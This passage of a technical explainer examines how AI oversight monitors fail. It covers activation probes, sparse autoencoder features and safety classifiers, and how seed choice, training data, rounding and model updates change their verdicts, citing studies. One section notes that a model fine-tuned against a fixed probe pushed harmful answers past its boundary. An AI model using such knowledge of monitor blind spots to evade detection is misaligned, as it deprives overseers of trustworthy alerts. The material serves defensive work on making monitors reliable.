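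Abstention rates can differ greatly between groups. On Old Adult, the simple version with random forests declined 28% of men and 11% of women. The super version reduced this to 5% and 2%. Cooper and colleagues argue that uneven abstention may be better than predictions that are less accurate and more arbitrary for one group. That depends on the alternative process being at least as good and not causing harmful delays. A monitor's abstention rates should be broken down by language, topic and type of user, because one group may face most of the delays and manual checks.

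Rare classes may also be overrepresented among disputed cases. As on the CYP2D6-Sub benchmark mentioned earlier, Prastalo and Jablonka found higher churn in the rarer class on their two most imbalanced benchmarks, where it was two to four times as high. If the same is true of a monitor for rare harmful transcripts, those transcripts will be more likely to be disputed than harmless ones, and letting disputed actions proceed by default would be especially risky.

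### Classes discovered from data

So far, the classes have been fixed in advance. Sometimes a team derives them from the data instead, for example by clustering flagged transcripts into types of misbehaviour. Comparing two clusterings label by label doesn't work, because the cluster numbers are arbitrary and "cluster 1" in one run may be "cluster 2" in the next.

Consensus clustering, which Stefano Monti and colleagues introduced in 2003 for gene-expression data, avoids this problem by comparing pairs of items. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, repeatedly draws a random subsample of the items, and clusters each subsample. For items $i$ and $j$, the consensus matrix then contains

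$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of runs that put } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster}}{\text{number of runs that include both}}.$$

If two transcripts appear together in 128 runs and 120 of those put them in the same cluster, their entry in the consensus matrix is 0.94. An entry near 0 or 1 means that the runs consistently separate the pair or consistently group it. The analyst repeats the procedure with different numbers of clusters and looks for a number at which most entries are near 0 or 1. The analyst then groups items that have high entries with each other into the final consensus classes.

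A consensus matrix can look stable even when the data has no clusters, as Yasin Şenbabaoğlu, George Michailidis and Jun Li showed in 2014 using random data. Suppose 100 points are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, and the k-means algorithm, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster average, divides them into two clusters. With random subsamples of 80 points, the dividing line stays within about 0.03 of the middle in 95% of runs. Only about six points lie that close to the middle, so nearly nine in ten pairs have a matrix entry close to 0 or 1. The split is stable because the middle of the data barely moves between subsamples, even though there is no gap there.

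The remedy is to compare the result with null data, meaning simulated data without clusters:

1. Generate many datasets with the same number of items and the same correlations between features as the real data, but with only one cluster.
2. Run the whole consensus procedure on each, with the same number of clusters.
3. For each dataset, calculate the share of pairs with ambiguous entries, for example between 0.1 and 0.9.
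4. Check how often the null data produce a share as low as the real data do.

If many null datasets have as few ambiguous pairs as the real one, the apparent stability is no evidence of separate classes. If hardly any do, the real data differ from the null data, but not necessarily because they contain clusters. For example, the evenly spaced points would produce fewer ambiguous pairs than null data drawn from a normal distribution, where more points lie near the dividing line and the line moves more. The comparison would then wrongly suggest two clusters, so the null data should also match the general shape of the real data.

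## Testing probes that read a model's activations

Activation probes train quickly on stored activations, so a retraining experiment can include hundreds of them. How much those probes differ depends on their design, the training texts and how training ends.

### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token, and a probe turns these lists into one score for the whole text. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by a list of weights $w$, averages over the $m$ tokens and adds a constant $b$:

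$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w\cdot x_j + b.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until texts labeled harmful tend to get high scores and texts labeled harmless tend to get low ones. The team then uses separate validation texts to choose an operating threshold.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this design and several more complex ones to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each threshold minimizes a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure before the model answers. The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model computes anyway.

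### Why a logistic probe has a single optimum

Linear probes are often logistic regressions. If $x_i$ is the averaged activations of text $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one, training minimizes

$$L(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when scores have the wrong sign. The second is a regularization penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps the weights small. Together they make the loss strictly convex, which means that the loss halfway between any two different settings of $w$ and $b$ is lower than the average of their losses. Two different settings therefore can't both be optimal, because the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than either. Every run that reaches the optimum ends with the same probe, whatever its seed.

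This argument holds only with the penalty. A probe with 4,000 weights can nearly always separate 400 training texts perfectly, and doubling all the weights then lowers the first term further. Without a penalty there is no lowest point, so the trained probe depends on where training starts and stops.

The run also has to converge fully. If the penalty also covers $b$, a run that stops where the gradient has length $g$ is at most $g/\lambda$ from the optimum, and two such runs are at most $2g/\lambda$ apart. Training therefore has to continue longer under a weaker penalty before the seed stops affecting the result.

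Many probes in use don't meet the second condition, because their developers stop training when validation results no longer improve. Stopping early can make a probe better. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compared linear-regression probes that predict whether a language model's answers are correct. A probe scores 1 if it ranks the answers as well as possible and 0 if its ranking is random. Probes trained by gradient descent scored 0.52 on data like the training data and 0.26 on different tasks. The exact solution scored 0.39 and 0.05, and adding a penalty raised these scores to 0.44 and 0.11. Training to full convergence makes a probe repeatable, but developers still have to tune the penalty to get a good one.

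Once the seed no longer matters, the remaining variation comes mostly from the training data. The effect is easiest to calculate for a probe whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. With $N$ independent examples per class, the variance of each weight is

$$\frac{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of that activation within each class. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) confirms this decline experimentally in BERT, an older language model, using ten runs at each sample size. Four times as many examples halve the standard deviation of the weights. Since churn is roughly proportional to the size of score differences near the threshold, it should also fall by about half.

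### Probes that depend on the seed

More complex probes can have many optima. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, usually with several "heads" that each compute their own weighted average. Swapping two heads leaves every score, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If the loss were convex, the probe halfway between the original and the swapped version would be at least as good, even though its two heads would be identical and so equivalent to a single head. The same applies to multi-layer probes, because their hidden units can be swapped too. Optima can also differ by more than reordering, in ways that change the scores.

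Stacey and colleagues trained a multi-layer probe with five seeds and tested it on a set of science questions. The table gives the standard deviation of its score across seeds.

| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Different tasks | 0.10 | 0.18 |

For the final-layer probe trained on different tasks, the seed used in the main results scored −0.33, much worse than chance, while the average of five seeds was −0.02. Seeds that look interchangeable on familiar data can therefore differ on new data, as in the underspecification problem described earlier. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the spread is too large to judge from a single seed whether a probe generalizes.

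### Choosing the best seed

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. On test data, this reduced the weighted error by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed, though the median reduction across architectures was only 0.003.

Changing the architecture reduced test loss more than selecting the best seed did. With median seeds, the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the simple averaged linear probe. This gap of 0.039 is 13 times the median gain from seed selection and about 5 times the average gain. The best architectures beat the linear probes in nearly every bootstrap comparison, but the top three were too close to rank.

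The reported gains from seed selection are credible because they come from test prompts that played no part in the choice. The winner's validation result would have been too optimistic. If seeds produce normally distributed results, the best one is expected to exceed the average by the following amount on the data used to choose it:

| Seeds tried | Expected advantage of the best, in standard deviations |
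|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

This advantage appears even if all the seeds are equally good. The expected advantage on new data is

$$r \times \sigma_{\text{new}} \times \text{the value in the table},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ is the standard deviation across seeds on the new data and $r$ is the correlation between the seeds' results on the two datasets. Suppose ten probes detect 80% of harmful validation texts on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best will be expected to detect 84.6%. If the spread is the same on new texts but the correlation is 0.25, its expected detection rate there is only 81.2%.

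Kramár and colleagues also observe that the seed with the best test result often did much better than the one they had chosen, and suggest that better validation data might close some of the gap. Part of the gap would remain, because the best of 100 seeds on any test set leads partly by chance.

Picking a winner doesn't necessarily make the probe more stable. If a team plans to train ten probes and keep the best each time, every replicate in its retraining experiment should be the winner of ten new runs. Averaging the ten may be a better use of them. For linear probes, the average score is

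$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(w_k\cdot x+b_k)=\bar w\cdot x+\bar b,$$

which is just another linear probe. A bagged ensemble of linear probes can therefore run at the cost of one.

### The instruction in the training texts

Some choices made in building a probe's training data can stay the same however the examples are resampled. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined this in probes for deception. Their training texts combine a simple factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Each statement appears with both instructions, and the probe learns to tell which one came before it. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

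One study trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction, set of facts, layer and choice of tokens. It then calculated how much of the variance in AUC each factor explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
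| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on the alternatives the researchers tried. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, which covered behaviour as different as white lies and forgery and included seven controls unrelated to deception. Near-identical instructions would have explained less of the variance. The researchers compared only three layers in Gemma.

Even so, a bootstrap over the 200 or so facts in one training set would miss variation from the wording of the instruction, which may be the largest source. The team should also write several instructions that express the same intention, train probes with each, and compare their flags on the same transcripts. The study reports AUC, so it doesn't show how many individual verdicts would change with the wording.

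The best wording also depended on the kind of deception. Across ten test datasets, the standard instruction gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on held-out examples, gave 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers chose, for each dataset, the best of the instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception. They made those choices using results on the test data, so the 0.797 includes some selection bias. On one dataset, however, AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, probably too large a change to be luck. Instructions matched to the kind of deception also did better on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the kind in advance.

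### How many examples a concept needs

Real examples of misbehaviour are scarce, so many teams ask a language model to write training conversations. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 such conversations for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. In most cases, the study used eight different draws of examples at each training size.

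Checkervarty summarizes each learning curve by its half-gain size, the number of examples needed for half of the possible improvement in AUC. The median was 22 examples for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction-following. The concept and the test dataset together explained 42 to 45% of the variance in half-gain size on a logarithmic scale. The choice of language model, generator and prompt detail explained less than 10%, and the random draw of examples explained about a fifth.

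The concepts need different amounts of data because training on some kinds of conversation is a poor replacement for training on others. When training and test conversations were of the same kind, the half-gain size was 7 to 11 for all three concepts. When Checkervarty removed the tested kind from the training set, the high-stakes probe kept 95% of its improvement and the harmful-reply probe kept 90%, but the instruction-following probe kept only about two thirds. For example, a probe that has learned to recognize unjustified refusals may not recognize an answer that contradicts the document it should use.

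A team can estimate this in advance by training on one kind of conversation and testing on the others. If the average AUC of these tests is $T$ and there are $K$ kinds, a mixed training set needs roughly

$$1+2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a set of one kind. With six kinds and an AUC of 0.80, the factor is 3. This estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test datasets with real training examples, and for 8 of 13 with generated ones.

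If a new round of data collection could leave out some kinds of conversation, the experiment should resample whole kinds as well as single examples. An instruction-following probe is likely to be much less stable in that test than a high-stakes probe.

The eight draws provide little evidence about stability at the largest training size, because they all came from the same set of about 600 conversations. If each draw takes 590 of them without replacement, any two draws share about 98% of their examples, so the probes will agree more than they would if each were trained on newly generated conversations.

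### Rounding differences while the model runs

A frozen probe can also classify the same text differently because the same model produces slightly different activations each time. The cause is rounding, as in the training runs on graphics processors described earlier. The rounding errors can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together (the batch size), and they are larger when the system stores numbers with fewer digits.

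Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three language models. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe with one batch size and number format and tested it with others. When probes read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

To count individual changes, Khatri ran probes on two versions of the activations for the same item. The next table separates items by whether the model went on to write the same tokens in both runs, as checked at four positions.

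| Token the probe reads | Difference in accuracy (points) | Verdicts changed, all items | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the twentieth generated token, 12.9% changed among items whose text had diverged. The share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the difference in accuracy, because about as many changed in one direction as in the other.

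Generation amplifies rounding errors much as training does. When two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can decide which one the model writes, and every later token may then differ. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of items, and by the twentieth token, 25% of items had different tokens. With float32, which is more precise, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

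In these tasks, the correct label depends only on the prompt, so a changed verdict means one of the two runs was wrong. When a monitor classifies the model's answer instead, a changed verdict may not be an error, because the two runs can produce different answers that deserve different verdicts. To measure the probe alone, a team can save one answer and run the model over it under each configuration. Khatri recommends either fixing how the system processes the generated text or measuring the flip rate in the actual serving setup.

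Khatri did not vary the training seed. Repeating the training with the same seed reproduced every accuracy, which confirms that the comparison isolates the effect of inference but doesn't show how much a different seed would change the results. The tasks were also fairly easy. A safety probe with a very low false-positive rate may have more texts close to its threshold, and Khatri expects such probes to be more sensitive to differences in inference.

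### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labeled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns from unlabeled activations. It is a small neural network that approximates each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_k z_k d_k + c.$$

Each direction $d_k$ is a feature, $z_k$ is its strength on the current token, and $c$ is a constant. Most strengths are zero. Researchers or language models label a feature by looking at texts in which it is active. A team could then build a monitor that flags any text in which a feature labeled "deception" is strong.

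However, another training run may not find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their initial weights. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so they paired features across two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder, which computes each feature's strength, and the decoder, which holds its direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

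Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller autoencoders for the language model Pythia 160M shared 42%. When nine were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder still had no match in any of the others. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the training loss, which is not convex and has many local optima. Some of the unmatched features had clear, accurate labels, so a good label is not evidence that a feature will reappear with another seed.

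Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features fail to reappear and whether they matter. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature had a close match in the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These shares can't be compared directly with the 30% figure because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

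Removing the stable features made the reconstructed activations much less accurate and worsened GPT-2's text predictions, while removing four times as many unstable features had little effect. Unstable features were active less often and responded more to word fragments and punctuation.

The unstable features from different runs also covered some of the same space, even though few of them matched individually. When several real features lie in the same plane, two autoencoders may both find the plane but describe it with different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly all.

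The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. Its unstable features occupied the equivalent of 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, so even a random direction would lie largely within their subspace. The researchers say their results support a possible mechanism but don't prove that it causes every unstable feature.

### A monitor based on one feature

If only 30% of features are shared, a monitor based on a single feature may be impossible to rebuild from another training run. The team has to save the autoencoder along with the feature's number, since feature 12,345 in a new autoencoder will be unrelated to the original one. Saving the autoencoder keeps the monitor's definition fixed, but the choice of feature still depends on one seed.

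A feature that reappears across seeds is a safer choice, but a few successful reruns are only weak evidence of stability. Both studies kept the training data and its order fixed, so the team should also retrain on new samples of text.

Matched features can still flag different texts. If activations varied equally in all directions, two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 would give scores with a correlation of 0.7. If those scores were normally distributed and each threshold flagged 1% of texts, only about a quarter of the texts flagged by one feature would also be flagged by the other. Real features are not normally distributed, and many matches are much closer than 0.7, so the team should compare the flags directly.

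Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features account for most of the average effect on ordinary text. This is also less reassuring for a monitor of rare behaviour, because a feature that responds to deception might hardly ever be active in such text. Removing it would then have little effect on the average, even if it were the only useful warning. To find out whether an unstable feature matters for oversight, the team has to test it on examples of the behaviour being monitored.

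A plausible label can't replace these checks. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic labeling still gave some features high scores, even though very few of the features were stable.

If the relevant features are unstable but lie in a shared subspace, a monitor can use several of them together. With labeled examples, a team can instead train a logistic probe directly on the activations, so the probe doesn't depend on the directions the autoencoder learned. The team can also pool features from several autoencoders and keep those that reappear most often. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, a new autoencoder built this way had more stable features and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. However, selecting for stability could remove a rare feature that the monitor needs.

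## Rechecking a monitor after an update

A monitor can become outdated even if it hasn't changed. If a developer fine-tunes or replaces the model it monitors, a frozen probe's weights may no longer fit the new activations.

After an update, a team needs to know which of three events has occurred, because each requires a different comparison on the same stored texts.

| What changed | Comparison | What the changed verdicts show |
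|---|---|---|
| Only the watched model | The frozen monitor on the old and new activations | The effect of the update |
| Only the monitor | The old and retrained monitors on the same activations | Ordinary retraining churn |
| Both | The old monitor on old activations, the new monitor on new ones | Both effects together |

When both the model and the monitor have changed, churn between replicate monitors trained on the old model provides a baseline. Suppose 3% of verdicts change. If the replicates already differ on 2.5% of texts, most of that change would have happened without the update. If they differ on 0.5%, the update is responsible for most of it.

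If the monitor classifies the model's answers, both versions should process the same saved answers, as in the serving comparison above. A later section separately covers whether the new model also behaves differently.

### How a frozen probe loses a distinction that still exists

A linear probe's score depends only on the activations' position along its weight vector $w$. After an update, the probe can therefore fail to distinguish harmful from harmless texts even if they remain far apart in the new activations, because they may now differ along a different direction.

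Suppose that the average activations of the two classes are a distance $D$ apart, and that activations vary normally around each average with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If $w$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the line between the averages, the probe's AUC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

With $D = 3\sigma$, the old probe's AUC is 0.98 when the directions match, 0.86 when an update has turned the line by 60°, and 0.5 at 90°. A new probe would still reach 0.98 in each case, because the classes are as far apart as before.

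An update can also add the same vector $c$ to all activations. Every score then changes by $w \cdot c$, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but some texts cross the threshold. If the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of them, an upward shift of one standard deviation raises the false-positive rate to 9.2%. An equal downward shift lowers it to 0.04%, but the monitor then misses more harmful texts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a shift of this kind in a model fine-tuned against a fixed probe. Harmful answers moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, although a fresh probe would still have separated the classes.

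Refitting a probe after an update doesn't always restore its original score. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding task lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

### Duan's benchmark

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) tested frozen linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. There were four kinds of monitor, one each for detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them (the "refusal-compliance" monitor).

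Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Three were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. These were trained on general instructions, safety data and the removal of personal information. Three more updates merged those adapters into the model's own weights. The last, trained on safety data, was a QLoRA adapter, which sits on top of a quantized model.

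With six layers and five probe seeds, the design has 2,880 cells. Duan completed only 2,520 of them because three of the quantized versions were available for Qwen alone. A "big drop" is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" is an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
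| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

LoRA and merged LoRA damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage came from the new weights rather than from how they were served. QLoRA's higher figure is harder to interpret because its only adapter was trained on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages three kinds of training data. The difference could therefore come from the method, the data or both.

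The 2,520 cells are also not fully independent, since they come from only 21 updated models. Duan's interval of 40 to 47% for big drops after LoRA treats all 720 LoRA cells as independent, although they come from only six adapters. The contrast between fine-tuning and quantization is large enough to hold despite this dependence, but the exact percentages could change considerably with other adapters.

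The monitors also differed greatly. The next table gives the median change in recall (the share of positive texts detected) at two false-positive rates across all updates, including quantization.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% |
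| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% |

The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but it lost almost 12 points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so AUC alone can understate how much a monitor has worsened. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative texts, and the threshold for a 1% rate therefore depends on the one or two that scored highest.

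Duan also trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. In the median cell, the new probes recovered 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly changed how the activations encoded the distinction rather than erasing it. In a comparison of 12 cells, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 of AUC, while probes on prompts lost 0.030.

Both models are small by current standards, and all the fine-tuning used low-rank adapters. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a probe on a much larger model would still work after full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a new release.

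### When the threshold fails and AUC does not

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied public model releases and post-training steps. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, froze it, and measured the false-positive rate on the new model.

In 10 of 18 cases the rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so Duan's criteria would have flagged none of the 18. Two cases show the extremes:

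| Update | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | About 1% to 0.06% | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The second is more dangerous for an overseer because the monitor raises fewer alerts while missing far more. Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine cases, most of which compared a base model with its instruction-tuned successor. The other nine cases also used a different input format, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the type of update.

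A team can detect such changes without labeled harmful texts by running stored harmless texts through the new model. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of their old scores, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those of their new scores, and $T$ the threshold. The estimated ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one is

$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

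With a threshold of −0.5, the estimated rate rises from 1.0% to 5.4% when the mean rises from −4 to −3.4 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.8. Shire and Kim raise an alarm when the estimated rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. Across the layers of their first group of models, this rule caught 92% of the cases in which the actual rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUC. It raised no alarm in 90% of the remaining cases.

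The repair is to choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored harmless texts on the new model. In the first nine cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, but it can't repair a damaged ranking.

### Realignment

Realignment translates the new activations back into the old model's coordinates and leaves the probe alone. The team runs the same unlabeled texts through both models, which gives pairs of old activations $x_i$ and new activations $x'_i$. It then looks for a matrix $A$ that turns the new into the old, for example by minimizing

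$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - A x'_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert^2.$$

The second term is a penalty like the one in a logistic probe. An alternative called Procrustes restricts $A$ to rotations and reflections. For each new text, the frozen probe scores $Ax'$ instead of $x'$.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. In 105, the probe was not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. Personal-information monitors returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Harmful-request monitors returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the monitors worse, so realignment needed correctly matched pairs.

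A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, so success in all 111 cases doesn't establish full recovery. For example, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The averages for the two monitors above are much better than this minimum.

Realignment can also leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tested it in three sets of nine cases. With the penalized map, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with Procrustes in 13, even though AUC held up. The algebra suggests one reason. For a linear probe,

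$$w\cdot(Ax') = (A^{\top}w)\cdot x',$$

so realignment amounts to building a new linear probe with weights $A^{\top}w$. With the penalized map, this is exactly the probe one would get by training on the new activations to predict the old scores. Such predictions usually vary less than the scores they imitate, which changes how many texts reach a fixed threshold. A team that realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold as well.

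The same algebra shows that realignment copies the old probe's mistakes along with its correct classifications. Realignment also requires activations from the old model, so the team must keep that model or store its activations before the update. The paired texts should include the kinds of misuse the monitor is meant to catch, because a map fitted only to ordinary text may be inaccurate on other text.

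### Probes based on anchor examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the model's own coordinates. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe every input by its angular distance to each of them:

$$r_k(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{x\cdot a_k}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert a_k\rVert}\right),$$

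where $a_k$ is the activation vector of anchor $k$. The probe takes these distances as its input. With 300 anchors it always receives 300 numbers, even if another model has more layers or longer activation vectors. In the "global" version, $x$ joins the activations from several layers into one long vector.

To test updates, researchers trained probes to recognize unsafe prompts and then fine-tuned the models on refusals. The table shows the change in AUC, in hundredths, across two amounts of training data.

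| Model and update | Standard probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −8.0 to −9.7 | −4.0 to −6.8 | −3.3 to −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −9.3 to −9.8 | −7.1 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −5.1 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −4.8 to −5.8 | −6.7 to −7.5 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

Global anchored probes clearly lost less performance than standard ones, but anchoring may not be the main reason. On the larger model, single-layer anchored probes did worse than standard probes. The global probes combined six layers, while each standard probe used one, so part of the benefit may come from using more layers.

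The results also don't fit the explanation that the update rotates all activations together. Such a rotation would preserve the angles between inputs and anchors if the new model processed both. The main test kept the anchors' old activations, but recomputing them with the new model brought no reliable gain.

The refusal-compliance monitor was the most stable of the four in Duan's benchmark, with big drops in at most 12% of its fine-tuned cells. Bakker and Louizos used the same prompt collection, XSTest, and the same 7-billion-parameter model, but found that standard probes lost about 5 to 8 points on average. A monitor that works after one fine-tuning run may therefore fail after another, so a team can't skip rechecking a type of monitor just because it was stable in a published benchmark.

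Anchored probes can also move to an entirely different model, and they kept on average at least 85% of their AUC above chance when they did. The failures are hard to foresee:

- A probe for whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, where a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.
- Probes for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although that model's own probe worked well.
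- Probes for unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts had an AUC of 0.86 on models from the original group, 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B. The last two figures are imprecise because few of those models' answers were unsafe.

In the first two cases, the information was present in the new model but the transferred probe failed to use it, and only labeled examples would have revealed this.

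### Does tiny drift ruin safety classifiers?

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report that an embedding drift of 0.02, which they describe as about 1° or 2% of the embedding's length, reduces a toxicity classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. Each embedding is the activation vector of a text's last token, scaled to length 1. They simulated the drift by adding artificial noise to the embeddings and rescaling them, without updating any model.

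For their main type of noise, the formula applies 0.02 to each coordinate separately. With 896 coordinates, the whole noise vector has a typical length of

$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60,$$

which is 60% of the embedding's length. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so the angle between the old and new vectors is about $\arctan 0.60 \approx 31°$. A drift of 1° would require noise of only about 0.0006 per coordinate. The first noisy test that Sahoo and colleagues describe in detail used 0.028, or about 40°.

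Their own explanation doesn't predict a collapse at 0.02 either. They calculate that the squared signal is 2.8 times the noise variance, so a typical score is 1.7 noise standard deviations from the boundary, and noise would push it across about 5% of the time. The damage could be greater if the embeddings differ little from one another, because the classifier rescales each coordinate by its natural variation.

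For a second type, "directional" drift, the formula adds one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. This does produce a drift of about 1°, but it moves all scores by nearly the same amount, so it should barely affect AUC. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report near-chance results for all types of drift at the largest magnitudes, which is hard to reconcile with that formula. They acknowledge in their appendix that the noise may not resemble real updates.

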